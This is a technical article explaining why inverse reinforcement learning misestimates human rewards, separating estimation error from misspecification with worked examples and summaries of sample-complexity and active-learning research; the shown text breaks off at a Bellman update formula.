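# Why learned models of human reward go wrong: too little demonstration data and wrong assumptions in the learning algorithm

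## What a learned human reward model is and the two sources of its error

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a branch of machine learning for inferring what a person wants from what they do. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function, a rule that gives each situation and action a number for how much somebody wants it, and searches for behaviour that collects a lot of reward. IRL starts with recorded behaviour and searches for a reward function that would explain it. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) connects IRL to revealed preference, a similar idea in economics and psychology. IRL differs mainly in that it deals with sequences of decisions, where an action matters partly because of where it leads.

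Reward functions are hard to write by hand, which is much of the method's appeal. In *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) give the examples of a robot arm that should grasp an object safely and a language model that should keep a polite tone. For tasks like these, a machine can usually score well on the written rule in some way the rule's author never intended.

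A machine could simply copy a person without learning a reward, but a reward function can also guide it in a new environment. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, explain that this is useful because nobody knows in advance where the machine will have to act. The new environment may have a different starting point or different dynamics (the probabilities with which actions lead from one state to the next). Using a reward from one environment to choose actions in another is called transfer. Errors in the reward matter more under transfer, because some environments amplify small disagreements between the learned reward and the true one. Skalse and Abate remark that a wrong reward is acceptable to someone who only wants a good imitation, but not to someone who wants to know a person's preferences.

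A learned reward can be wrong because the model was trained on too few of the person's choices, or on choices from too few situations. It can also be wrong because the algorithm relies on a false assumption about how people choose or what they care about, and then more choices of the same kind will not correct the error. The two errors look much the same in the output, since both produce a wrong reward value, but an example with a single unknown is enough to distinguish them.

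### A delayed prize

Suppose a person repeatedly chooses between taking 1 unit of reward now and waiting three steps for a prize. The prize is worth θ units to the person, and the true value of θ is 4. A program, called the learner, has to infer θ from these choices.

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, where a state is the situation in which the person acts. A demonstration is a recorded sequence of states and the actions the person took in them. In the prize example, the person has a choice in only one state, so a single number, the probability of waiting, describes the person's policy, and each demonstration is one choice.

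The person cares less about rewards that come later. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1. This person's γ is 0.7, so a delay of three steps reduces the prize's value from 4 units to 0.7³ × 4 = 1.372 units. That is more than 1, so a person who always took the better option would always wait.

Real people are less regular, and the learner needs some account of how wants turn into actions. This account is the behavioural model. A common one is Boltzmann rationality, under which people take an action with probability proportional to the exponential of its value:

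P(action a) = exp(β·Q(a)) / Σ exp(β·Q(a′)),

where Q(a) is the total discounted reward the person can expect after taking a and acting well from then on, and the sum runs over all the available actions. The number β is the temperature parameter. It sets how strongly choices follow value: a high β means the person nearly always takes the best action, and a β near zero means the choices are close to random. With only two options the formula reduces to the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), applied to β times the difference in value. Take β = 1. The person then waits with probability

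σ(0.343·4 − 1) = σ(0.372) = 0.592,

or about 59 times in 100.

Skalse and Abate list Boltzmann rationality as one of three standard behavioural models. The second assumes that people always act optimally. The third, maximum causal entropy, assumes that they maximise reward plus a bonus for behaving randomly. For a one-off choice like this one, it gives the same probabilities as the Boltzmann formula.

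The learner in this example is wrong only about the discount factor, which it assumes is 0.9 when the person's is 0.7. It correctly assumes that the person is Boltzmann-rational, and it has the right β, delay and value for the immediate reward. The mistake is easy to make because, as Skalse and Abate point out, researchers often choose the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily, and it is hard to establish afterwards which value the observed agent used.

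Many popular IRL algorithms infer the reward by maximum likelihood, which means that they choose the reward under which the recorded actions were most probable. Hong and colleagues write this as choosing θ to minimise

−(1/n) Σ log π̃(aₜ | sₜ; θ),

where n is the number of recorded choices, aₜ is the action the person took in state sₜ, and π̃ is the policy the learner assumes a person with reward θ would follow. With one repeated choice the solution is simple: pick the θ whose predicted probability of waiting equals the share of times the person waited. After very many choices that share is 0.592. Under the assumed discount factor the prize keeps 0.9³ = 0.729 of its value, so the learner solves

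0.729θ − 1 = 0.372

and settles on θ = 1.88, less than half the true value.

The learner assumes that three steps of delay reduce the prize's value by 27 per cent, but for this person they reduce it by 66 per cent. Its assumption rules out strong impatience, so it can only fit the person's fairly frequent refusals to wait by assigning the prize a low value.

If an assistant acting for the person uses this estimate, it can choose wrongly even when discounting doesn't matter. For example, it might have to choose between a sure 2.5 units now and the prize now. The person would want the prize, which is worth 4, but the assistant takes the 2.5 units because it estimates the prize's value at 1.88.

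The same assistant would have done well on the original question. It values waiting at 0.729 × 1.88 = 1.372, exactly as the person does, and it predicts the person's choices perfectly. Testing it on a million more choices between 1 unit now and the prize in three steps would reveal no error. The reward can't be observed directly, and Steinhardt and Evans warn in the AI Alignment Forum's sequence on value learning that machine learning is good at predicting observable variables but offers much less help in determining whether a model has the right values for unobservable ones.

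### Splitting the error

Any mismatch between what the learner assumes and how the data came about is a misspecification, and here it is the 0.9. The value on which such a learner settles as its data grow without limit is the pseudo-true reward, here 1.88. With that number in hand one can split the learner's error exactly:

estimate − true reward = (estimate − pseudo-true reward) + (pseudo-true reward − true reward).

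The first bracket is the estimation error, which comes from having a finite sample and shrinks as more data of the same kind come in. The second bracket is the misspecification error, which comes from the false assumption and stays the same size however much of that data the learner gets.

Suppose the learner has seen only twenty choices, and the person happened to wait in fourteen of them. The share of waits is 0.7, so the learner solves 0.729θ − 1 = log(0.7/0.3) = 0.847, which gives θ = 2.53. The total error is 2.53 − 4 = −1.47. It is the sum of the estimation error, 2.53 − 1.88 = +0.65, and the misspecification error, 1.88 − 4 = −2.12, which partly cancel because they have opposite signs.

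In this sample the cancellation leads the assistant to the right decision by luck, because 2.53 is more than 2.5 and so it takes the prize, as the person would wish. With twenty choices, a learner that assumes the wrong discount factor gets this decision right only when the person waits at least fourteen times, which happens in about 23 per cent of samples. With two thousand choices, it almost never gets the decision right. A learner that assumes the correct discount factor of 0.7 gets it right in about 86 per cent of samples of twenty, and that figure approaches 100 with more data.

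### Why the estimate settles on the wrong value

The prize example can be solved by hand, but the same thing happens whenever someone fits a wrong model by maximum likelihood. The explanation uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If g is the distribution the data come from and f is a model of it, the divergence of f from g is the average of log(g(x)/f(x)) over data x drawn from g. It is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise.

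The Stanford statistics lecture notes *MLE under model misspecification* (2016) give a short version of the argument. Maximum likelihood chooses the θ with the highest average of log f(x|θ) over the recorded data. As the data grow, this average approaches its expected value under the true distribution g, which equals the expected value of log g(x) minus the KL divergence of the model from g. Since log g(x) does not depend on θ, the θ that makes the data most probable is, in the long run, the one that minimizes the KL divergence. The smallest divergence is zero if the model contains g, in which case the learner finds g; otherwise the learner finds the distribution in the model with the smallest KL divergence from g. This result requires that the closest distribution be unique and that the model have some smoothness.

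White (1982), *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models*, is the standard reference for the exact conditions. It shows that the estimator still has a well-defined limit under a wrong model, and that this limit may or may not be the right value for the quantity one cares about. In the delayed prize example, the learner converges to the correct probability of waiting but the wrong value of the prize. The learned value of 1.88 gives a KL divergence of zero, while the true value of 4 fits poorly, because a person who discounted at 0.9 would wait for a prize worth 4 87 per cent of the time, and this person doesn't.

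A Bayesian learner does no better. It keeps a probability for every possible θ, rather than one best estimate, and updates these probabilities after each choice, but it can still become nearly certain of a wrong answer when its assumptions are off. Suppose it considers only two values for the prize, 1.88 and 4, and starts with even odds. Each time the person waits, the odds in favour of 1.88 are multiplied by 0.592/0.872, or 0.68, because a more valuable prize makes waiting more likely. Each time the person takes the 1 unit, they are multiplied by 0.408/0.128, or 3.18. After twelve waits and eight refusals, the odds are about 100 to 1 for 1.88. After a hundred choices in the same proportion, they are about ten billion to 1. The learner cannot attribute the refusals to impatience, so it treats each one as evidence that the prize is worth less.

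*Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (Berk, 1966) shows that, under certain conditions, the posterior (the probabilities after updating) ends up confined to a particular set of parameter values even when the model is false. This set contains only the true value if the model is correct but may contain several values if it is not, and Berk gives an example in which the posterior keeps shifting among them. *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) proves that, under conditions on the model and the prior, the posterior concentrates near the values that minimise the KL divergence, even in models with infinitely many parameters.

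*Bernstein-von Mises theorem for log-concave posteriors* (Brunel, 2026) shows how fast the learner's confidence grows. For a broad class of models that includes the logistic choice model, the posterior approaches a bell curve around the maximum-likelihood estimate, and the curve's width shrinks as one over the square root of the number of observations. Brunel calls a model misspecified when the prior rules out the parameter value that generated the data. By that definition, the learner in the delayed-prize example has a well-specified model, because at θ = 1.88 its model produces exactly these choices, with a 0.592 chance of waiting. The learner's false assumption is about how to interpret θ, which does not affect the model's fit to the data.

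### How the errors change with more data

For the delayed prize, the width can be calculated from the probability of waiting, p, and the number of choices, n. The large-sample standard error of log(p/(1 − p)) is 1/√(n·p(1 − p)). Dividing this by the weight the learner puts on the prize, which is 0.729 under the false assumption and 0.343 under the true one, gives the standard error for θ. The table lists the results with the mean squared error, which is the squared misspecification error plus the squared standard error.

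| Choices | Assuming γ = 0.9 (false) | Mean squared error | Assuming γ = 0.7 (true) | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.88 ± 1.14 | 5.78 | 4 ± 2.42 | 5.87 |
| 20 | 1.88 ± 0.62 | 4.88 | 4 ± 1.33 | 1.76 |
| 2,000 | 1.88 ± 0.06 | 4.49 | 4 ± 0.13 | 0.02 |

The learner with the false assumption has the smaller standard error in every row. It assumes the prize weighs heavily in the person's decision, so the same random variation in the share of waits changes its estimate less. Anyone who judged the two learners by their error bars alone would pick the wrong one. With twenty choices, the true value is already 3.4 standard errors from 1.88, and with two thousand it is 34 standard errors away.

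These standard errors correctly describe how the estimate scatters around 1.88, but this is something of a special case. The Stanford notes give the general formula, called the sandwich variance, which reduces to the textbook formula when the model is true. It also does so in the prize example, because the fitted model happens to reproduce the choice probability exactly. In richer problems a false model usually can't reproduce everything, and the two formulas give different results. *Variational bagging* (2025), which deals with uncertainty in Bayesian models, points out that the usual posterior therefore generally has the wrong spread under misspecification. A 95 per cent interval need not contain even the pseudo-true value 95 per cent of the time, let alone the true one.

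Surprisingly, at six choices (the top row of the table), the learner with the false assumption is slightly closer to the truth on average. Its mean squared error after n choices is 4.49 + 7.79/n, against 35.19/n for the learner with the true assumption. The two errors are equal at n = 6.1, so the false assumption gives the better estimate on average when there are six or fewer choices.

A large-sample formula is not very reliable for a sample of six. About one time in twenty-one, all six choices are the same, so the likelihood has no finite maximum and the estimate is infinite under either assumption. A common fix is to add half a choice to each tally. Calculated over every possible outcome of six choices, the mean squared error is then 5.8 with the false discount factor and 5.9 with the true one. At seven choices it is 5.6 with the false one and 5.2 with the true one, so the false assumption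 still gives the lower error at six choices but not at seven. This result depends on the fix. If the learner instead keeps the raw tallies and limits θ to the range from 0 to 8, the true assumption gives the lower error at six choices too, 5.7 against 6.1.

The false discount factor can help by keeping the estimate low when a handful of choices would otherwise make it vary widely, but a sensible limit on θ does the same without causing a lasting error. If the two discount factors are swapped, so that the person uses 0.9 and the learner assumes 0.7, the learner settles on 8.50, more than twice the true value, with a larger standard error than the correct assumption would give. By the large-sample formula, this learner does worse at every sample size. A false assumption can therefore help when data are scarce if it errs in the direction that makes the estimate less variable. Even then, neither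 learner in the example is much use at six choices, where a typical error is 2.4 on a prize worth 4.

### When several rewards fit equally well

A third difficulty, ambiguity, can arise even when every assumption is true and data are unlimited. Several reward functions then explain the observed behaviour equally well under the assumed behavioural model. If the learner has the correct discount factor of 0.7 but is unsure of β, it can infer from the share of waits only that β(0.343θ − 1) = 0.372. A prize worth 4 to a person with β = 1 satisfies this equation, as does a prize worth 3.46 to a steadier person with β = 2 or 5.08 to a more erratic person with β = 0.5. Every θ above 2.92 fits for some β. More choices of the same kind would not narrow this range, because they would only confirm that the person waits 59.2 per cent of the time.

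An ambiguous problem leaves a range of possible answers that includes the true one, and a learner can report the whole range. Misspecification is different because a false assumption can exclude the true answer from that range, as the 0.9 did.

It also complicates the split of the error, which requires a single pseudo-true reward to measure from. Hong and colleagues assume that one reward fits best so that they can study misspecification by itself, though they call the assumption rather strong. Skalse and Abate object that most real cases violate it. One solution is to add a convention that picks a single reward from those that fit, as *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) does.

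In the maximum-entropy model, which the paper uses, a good fit proves little. The paper starts by observing that if every action has some chance of occurring, a reward equal to the logarithm of the probability that the person takes each action explains the behaviour perfectly. For the delayed prize, this reward is −0.524 for waiting and −0.896 for taking the 1 unit. The difference is 0.372, as it should be, but the two numbers contain no information about what the prize is worth or how long it takes to arrive.

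To single out one reward, the user fixes a normalisation, such as requiring that doing nothing always has reward zero or that the rewards of the available actions average to zero in every state. The method, called GenPQR in the paper, then needs only standard tools. A classifier estimates the probability that the person takes each action. A series of regressions solves an equation for the long-run value of the logarithms of those probabilities, and subtraction gives the reward that satisfies the normalisation.

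The paper distinguishes behavioural misspecification, where the person does not follow the assumed decision model, from statistical misspecification, where the classifier or the regressions are too limited to represent what they are meant to estimate. Under behavioural misspecification, the model still implies a unique reward, given the normalisation, but this may differ from the reward the person actually has. The paper's guarantees bound only the distance between the estimate and the model-implied reward. For the delayed prize, such guarantees would cover the scatter around 1.88 but not the 2.12 units between 1.88 and 4.

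The paper also shows when that distinction doesn't matter. If the dynamics and the discount factor stay the same, any reward that fits the behaviour ranks policies in the same way as the normalised one, so there is no need to recover the exact numbers. They matter once somebody changes the dynamics or the discounting, or wants to read the reward as a description of the person. This is consistent with the prize example, where the assistant went wrong only after the delay was removed.

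In a synthetic environment with a known reward, the paper compared GenPQR with DeepPQR, an earlier method that relies on one reference action. When that action was rare in the data, the mean squared error of the recovered reward, averaged over 100 runs, was 0.91 for GenPQR and 2.60 for DeepPQR with 200 recorded trajectories. With 1,000 trajectories, it was 0.76 for GenPQR and 1.48 for DeepPQR. Five times the data should cut pure sampling noise to a fifth, but GenPQR's error fell by only about a sixth. Much of the remaining error must have had another source, presumably what the neural networks could represent or how well they had trained.

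The bound itself, leaving aside constants and logarithms, has this form:

error ≲ (√C / (1 − γ)) · (ε + √(d₁/n) + √(d₂/n) / √p).

Here n is the number of recorded transitions, d₁ and d₂ measure how flexible the regressions and the classifier are, and ε is the part of the truth that the regressions cannot represent. The two terms containing n are estimation error, and halving them takes four times the data. The term ε does not shrink with n, so the bound includes some misspecification error even when the person behaves exactly as assumed. The factor 1/(1 − γ) is 10 for a discount factor of 0.9 and 100 for 0.99, so each small mistake about a person's behaviour matters more the further ahead they look.

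The remaining factors depend on which choices are in the learner's data. The number p is a lower bound on the probabilities of the person's actions, so an action that the person takes one time in a hundred multiplies the classifier's share of the error by ten. This makes it hard for the method to learn from a person who almost never errs. C measures how well the recorded states and actions cover those on which the normalisation relies. If the recordings leave some of them out entirely, C is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee, however large n is.

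## Too little demonstration data

A learner can have too few demonstrations, or many demonstrations from only a few situations. Collecting more from the same situations solves the first problem but may not help with the second. Both problems can mislead a learner even if its behavioural model is exactly right, so we assume for now that it is, including its discount factor and temperature.

### How many demonstrations are enough

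How much demonstration data is enough depends on what the learner has to get right. The least demanding goal is to do as well as the expert (whoever gives the demonstrations) in the same environment, which doesn't require finding the true reward. Abbeel and Ng set this goal in their 2004 work on apprenticeship learning. *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Komanduru and Honorio, 2019) describes it as finding a policy whose value is close to the expert's under some unspecified true reward.

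In the delayed prize example, copying the person is much easier than estimating what the prize is worth. A program that waits 59.2 per cent of the time, as the person does, earns what the person earns, whatever the prize is worth. After twenty recorded choices, the copied share is typically off by 11 percentage points. Waiting is worth only 0.372 units more than taking the 1 unit, so this error changes the program's average earnings by about 0.04 units. From the same twenty choices, even a learner with the correct discount factor estimates the prize's value with a standard error of 1.33.

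Komanduru and Honorio look for a reward function that makes the expert's policy optimal in the real environment. They assume that the learner already knows this policy in full and needs to estimate only the dynamics, from observed transitions (a state, an action and the state that followed). Their bound is therefore on the number of observed transitions, not the number of human choices.

They compare the expert's action in each state with every alternative. Choosing the expert's action over an alternative changes how often the expert can expect to visit each state later. The expert's gain is the sum of these changes, each multiplied by the state's reward, and a reward explains the policy if no such gain is negative. The margin, b, is the smallest gain under a suitable reward whose absolute values add up to 1. If every reward that fits leaves some alternative tied with the expert's action,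 the margin is zero. Even a tiny error in the estimated dynamics can then make it seem that no reward explains the policy, and no finite sample is enough. With a positive margin, the learned reward explains the expert's policy as long as the errors in the estimated visits are no larger than half of b.

With probability at least 1 − δ, this happens once the number of observed transitions reaches

(64 / (α·b²)) · (((n − 1)γ + 1) / (1 − γ)²)² · log(4nk/δ),

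where n is the number of states, k the number of actions, and α a lower limit on the chance of reaching any given state in one step from the start. With everything else fixed, this grows as n² log(nk), which computer scientists write as O(n² log(nk)), meaning "no faster than this, up to a constant factor". The constant is large. For ten states, four actions, a discount factor of 0.9, α and b both equal to 0.1, and 95 per cent confidence, the formula gives about 430 billion transitions. Most problems of that size presumably need far fewer. The formula is more useful for its proportions: halving the margin, for example, quadruples the requirement.

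Komanduru and Honorio (2021), in *A Lower Bound for the Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that every method needs at least on the order of n log n samples in the worst case, where n is the number of states. They constructed a large family of problems with two actions, each of which needs a different reward although the observed transitions look much alike. They then applied Fano's inequality, which limits how reliably any method can pick the right member of a family from limited data. For a hundred states, the upper bound is more than 100 times this lower bound before constants, so the number of samples needed in the worst case is known only to within a wide range.

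Neither bound says how accurate the reward itself is. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, aim to recover the whole set of rewards that would make the expert's policy optimal, which avoids having to choose one of them. They prove that any method needs at least on the order of

Ω( (H³·S·A / ε²) · (log(1/δ) + S) )

samples in the worst case. The Ω means "at least this fast, up to a constant factor". S is the number of states, A the number of actions, and H the horizon, the number of steps in an episode. The permitted probability of failure is δ. The permitted error is ε: every reward in the true set must have a counterpart in the estimated set that differs from it by at most ε in any state, action and step, and the other way round. Rewards lie between −1 and 1.

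With ten states, four actions, ten steps, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the first factor is 4 million and the second about 13, which gives 52 million samples, times a constant that the notation leaves out. Halving ε to 0.05 quadruples this to 208 million, because ε is squared. Doubling the horizon multiplies the requirement by eight, and doubling the number of states multiplies it by about 3.5. Raising confidence from 95 to 99 per cent, by cutting δ to 0.01, adds only 12 per cent. Metelli and colleagues also show that sampling every state and action equally often achieves this rate up to logarithmic factors.

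Their expert is always optimal, so it matters only whether the expert ever takes an action in a state, not how often. They prove that the true and estimated sets are at most 2ρ/(1 + ρ) apart, where ρ is the largest error in the learner's estimate of the problem, multiplied by the number of steps left. If the estimated dynamics are off by a total of 0.01 with ten steps left, ρ is 0.1 and the sets are at most about 0.18 apart. If the estimate wrongly rules out an action that the expert takes with ten steps left, ρ is 10 and the limit rises to 1.82, close to the maximum possible distance of 2.

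### Situations missing from the data

Metelli and colleagues study a setting where the learner can query the expert's action in any state, but recorded demonstrations include only the states the person happened to visit. If a person meets some state in 1 per cent of demonstrations, the chance that 50 independent demonstrations all miss it is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61 per cent. It takes 299 demonstrations to bring that chance below 5 per cent. If there are twenty such states, occurring independently, 50 demonstrations include all of them about one time in a hundred million, and 299 include all of them only 36 per cent of the time.

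Each visit to a state also shows only one choice. Seeing twenty choices in a state that comes up 1 per cent of the time takes about 2,000 demonstrations, and twenty choices were not enough to determine the prize. The gaps are probably harmful, because skilled people avoid trouble. Recordings of careful drivers contain few skids, but a car that learns from them will need to know what matters in a skid.

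If the expert never reaches a state, more demonstrations won't help, and the learned reward there depends on the algorithm's default. Komanduru and Honorio's method looks for the reward with the smallest total of absolute values, so any reward that the expert's policy doesn't constrain becomes zero. An older method that they use for comparison favours rewards that make the expert's action much better than the next best one. A Bayesian learner relies on its prior, the probabilities it started with. Metelli and colleagues assume that the expert is equally likely to take each action in a state where nobody has observed them.

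Suppose a second prize, also three steps away, is worth 6 units to the person but never appears in the recordings. A learner that favours small reward estimates values it at 0. A Bayesian learner whose prior centres on 3 values it at 3. A learner that assumes equal probabilities infers that the person is indifferent between this prize and 1 unit now, so under the Boltzmann model it values the prize at 1/0.343 = 2.92. All three learners have the same data and the same correct behavioural model, but nothing the person did supports any of these estimates.

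A default is an assumption about the reward, and a false one does more harm when there is less data. Suppose the true value of the first prize is 4, but a Bayesian learner begins with a bell-shaped prior for it, centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 2. By the large-sample approximation, its average estimate is 0 with no data, 1.6 after six choices, 2.8 after twenty and 3.98 after two thousand. The two sources of error therefore interact here, whereas the error from the false discount factor did not shrink with more data.

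Many IRL methods assume that reward depends only on the state, not on the action, which makes them more sensitive to small sampling errors. Suppose a person can choose between an action that leads to state X 51 per cent of the time and to state Y otherwise, and one that leads to each state half the time. If they take the first action, they must like X at least as much as Y. But a learner that estimates the 51 per cent as 49 will infer the opposite, and it takes some 10,000 observed transitions to tell 51 per cent from even odds with reasonable confidence. Metelli and colleagues prove that in such cases the set of inferred rewards can be wrong by at least 1, on their scale from −1 to 1, however small the error in the estimated transition probabilities. If the learner also allows for rewards that depend on the action, small errors in these estimates have only small effects.

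### Different rewards, same behaviour

Even when the person visits every state many times, one environment usually leaves part of the reward undetermined. In 1999 Ng, Harada and Russell described a way of changing a reward function without changing the best policy, called potential shaping. One gives each state s any number Φ(s), its potential, and adds

γ·Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)

to the reward for every step. Along any path, each state's potential comes in on arrival and goes out again on departure, and the discounting makes the two cancel. Only the potential of the starting state remains, provided the end state has potential zero, and that is the same for every policy.

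In an example with three states (home, café and end), a person at home can either stay in, which is worth 1 unit and ends the day, or walk to a café. At the café they have a drink, and then the day ends. The walk is worth 0 to them and the drink is worth 4. If γ is 0.5 and β is 1, going to the café is worth 0 + 0.5 × 4 = 2, so the person goes with probability σ(2 − 1) = 0.731.

If the café now has a potential of 4 and the other states have 0, the walk gains 0.5 × 4 = 2 units and the drink loses 4. This reward function describes somebody who enjoys the walk and doesn't care about the drink. Going to the café is still worth 2 + 0 = 2, and the person still goes 73.1 per cent of the time. A million recorded days would not distinguish the two reward functions, but an assistant that could have the drink delivered to the house would need the correct one.

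The learner can find out whether the person goes for the walk or the drink if it sees them act under different dynamics. Suppose the café is shut half the time, and the person discovers this only on arrival and goes without a drink that day. Let x be the value of the walk and y the value of the drink, and fix the value of staying in at 1. In the first environment, the person's choices show that x + 0.5y = 2. In the second, somebody who goes for the walk will go as often as before, but somebody who goes for the drink will walk on only half the days, which gives x + 0.25y = 1. The only solution to both equations is x = 0 and y = 4.

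This works because the shaped reward gives the walk credit based on how often it led to the drink under the old dynamics. Once the walk leads to the drink less often, that credit is too large.

The two environments have to differ enough for the estimate to be precise. With 200 recorded days in each, the estimate of the drink's value is 4 ± 0.85 if the café is shut half the time in the second environment. If it is shut only 5 per cent of the time, the same number of days gives 4 ± 8.9, because the learner divides the sampling noise by a difference one-tenth as large.

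According to Skalse and Abate, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch showed in 2021 that combining information from several environments reduces ambiguity about a person's reward, if the person follows the maximum causal entropy model and the reward depends on the state and the action. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) write in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that this and later work established that two environments with sufficiently different dynamics can be enough to resolve the ambiguity.

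### Letting the learner choose the situations

If some environments are more informative than others, a learner could need fewer demonstrations by choosing which environments to observe. In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Amin, Jiang and Singh worked out how much this can help in an ideal case. In their setup, a person has one unknown reward that stays the same across tasks, such as a concern for other road users, and each task adds a known reward, such as points for parking the car. No single task reveals the unknown reward, but two candidates for it lead to the same optimal behaviour in every possible task only if they differ by the same constant in every state, which has no practical consequences.

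In Amin and colleagues' construction, the learner sets up an environment where every state offers two actions, staying there for good or leaving for a reference state with a reward of zero. The person stays if the state's unknown reward plus the task reward is positive, and leaves if it is negative. By setting the task reward to the negative of the midpoint of the remaining range, the learner halves the range with each demonstration. Each demonstration covers all the states at once, so the number required doesn't depend on the number of states. Starting from a range of −1 to 1, seven demonstrations determine every reward to within 0.01, and ten to within 0.001. The proof varies the task rewards, but Amin and colleagues note that a slightly more complex proof varies only the environment.

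The requirement here grows only as log(1/ε), far more slowly than the 1/ε² of Metelli and colleagues. This slower growth depends on a person who never errs, demonstrations that reveal their complete optimal behaviour, and a learner that can choose its tasks. Amin and colleagues also consider a learner that can't choose. It proposes a policy for each task it is given, and the person corrects it only if the policy falls short by more than ε. With d unknown reward parameters, their algorithm needs at most 2d(d + 1)·log(4√d/ε) corrections, which is about 1,065 for ten parameters and ε = 0.1. In the worst case, every algorithm needs on the order of d log(1/ε) corrections. If the person corrects the learner with single trajectories instead of whole policies, the upper bound grows as d²/ε² up to logarithms, so halving ε roughly quadruples it. A learner that keeps getting the same task may never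 discover the person's reward, but it doesn't need to, because it can repeat what the person showed it the first time.

Villin and colleagues study a more realistic version. The expert chooses with some randomness, following the maximum causal entropy model with a temperature that the learner knows, and the learner can pick only from a fixed list of environments. For instance, a robotics laboratory can easily change an object's weight or friction but needs a skilled operator for every demonstration.

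Their analysis uses curvature, which measures how strongly the expert's behaviour responds when the reward changes in a given direction. In the café example, one direction raises the value of the drink by 1 and lowers that of the walk by 0.5. When the café is always open, this change does not affect the choice, so the curvature is zero and no number of trajectories can show how far the true reward lies in that direction. When the café is shut half the time, the same change makes going there 0.25 units less attractive, and the learner can measure the effect. Villin and colleagues find two causes of zero curvature, potential shaping and states that the person cannot reach. Ambiguity and missing situations are therefore the same kind of problem, because in both the reward can change without affecting the recorded behaviour.

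The learner adds up the curvature from the environments it has already used and picks the environment that offers the most information where that total is still small. This calculation relies on a rough estimate of the reward, so the method starts with a warm-up that cycles through all the environments.

After the warm-up, the worst loss in any environment on the list shrinks in proportion to 1/n, up to logarithmic factors, where n is now the number of rounds of demonstrations. The loss is how much worse the person does when a machine acts on the learned reward instead of the true one. The number of environments on the list affects only the warm-up. After that, the bound on the loss depends on how many independent directions of the reward the environments can reveal.

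The error in the learned reward shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the number of demonstrations, so halving it takes four times as many demonstrations. Halving the loss takes only about twice as many, because a policy close to the best one gives up very little, which makes the loss roughly proportional to the square of the error. In an environment that is not on the list, the loss also includes a term for the directions that none of the listed environments reveal, and more demonstrations do not reduce that term.

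### What the experiments found

Villin and colleagues tested the method on simulated experts. In the first experiment, each environment had 20 states and 5 actions, and the learner could choose from ten environments that shared a reward but differed in their dynamics. An automated search built these sets of ten environments to be equivalent, similar, evenly diverse or unevenly diverse. The learner saw one trajectory of 100 steps per round for 100 rounds, and the researchers repeated the experiment with 20 random seeds. They then used the learned rewards in 1,000 new environments. The table lists the worst loss in those environments, multiplied by 100, for several methods.

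| Method | Evenly diverse set | Unevenly diverse set |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice without a warm-up | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active choice after a warm-up | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Each environment in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Earlier method for choosing environments | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| IRL in one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Copying the expert in one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

In the evenly diverse set, most of the gain came from using several environments, and choosing which ones to use added little. Choice mattered more in the unevenly diverse set, where some environments gave the same information as others. When the environments were equivalent, all the methods did about equally well on the training set. In the last two rows, a reward learned in a single environment did worse in new environments than a plain copy of the expert's behaviour, which counts against the usual argument for IRL over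 copying.

In the second experiment, the learner chose among 100 mazes on a seven-by-seven grid, each with three goals. Active choice without a warm-up reached the same loss with 20 trajectories as going through the mazes in turn did with 100. The paper's claim of up to five times fewer demonstrations comes from this result. The version with a warm-up, which the guarantee requires, caught up only after about 60 trajectories.

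The learner often picked mazes in which walls blocked every goal. These mazes can still be informative. If the maze is otherwise open, the expert wanders at random, which shows that no reachable square is worth more than the others.

The guarantee doesn't cover these experiments. With the temperature and trajectory length that Villin and colleagues used, the formula for the warm-up requires more than 800,000 rounds, and they ran 100. They describe the requirement as conservative and treat the length of the warm-up as a setting to tune. The results are still good evidence for the selection rule in small simulated problems where the learner knows the dynamics and the expert behaves exactly as the learner assumes, but they don't show how the rule would do with people.

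### Experts who are slightly mistaken

An appendix to the paper relaxes the assumption that the behavioural model is exactly right. It lets the expert act on a reward that differs slightly from the true one, as a person might after slightly misunderstanding the task. The learner then recovers the reward the expert acted on. Its loss is at most the usual loss, which shrinks with more demonstrations, plus a term proportional to the expert's own loss, which more demonstrations do not reduce.

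A wrong temperature is a special case. In this model, behaviour depends only on the product of the temperature parameter β and the reward, so if the expert's β is 10 per cent higher than the learner assumes, the expert behaves as if every reward were 10 per cent larger. The limit on the extra loss grows with the square of the mismatch, so it is four times as high for a 20 per cent error as for a 10 per cent one.

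The proof applies only to very small mistakes. The permitted distance between the two rewards shrinks as trajectories get longer and choices less random. With the experiments' settings, it is about five millionths, for a reward vector of length at most 1. The proof doesn't cover even a 1 per cent error in the temperature unless the reward is close to zero. The method may well tolerate larger errors, but the appendix doesn't prove that it does.

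The proof also requires a single reward that explains the expert's behaviour in every environment on the list. A wrong discount factor breaks this condition. The learner that inferred a value of 1.88 for the delayed prize would infer 3.11 if the same prize were only one step away, so no single value fits both environments.

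## Wrong assumptions about how people choose

A learner can make other false assumptions about how people choose besides using the wrong discount factor. People also plan too few steps ahead, overlook options, misjudge what their actions will do, and act differently when they are trying to teach. If the behavioural model leaves out one of these habits, the learner attributes that habit's effects to the reward, and the direction of the error depends on which habit is missing.

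### Planning badly

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, compared several kinds of bad planning. They simulated the people, because nobody can look up a real person's reward function to check a learner's answer. Each simulated person plans with some version of the Bellman update, the standard calculation for looking ahead:

V(s) = maxₐ Σ P(s′ | s, a) · (r + γ·V(s′)).

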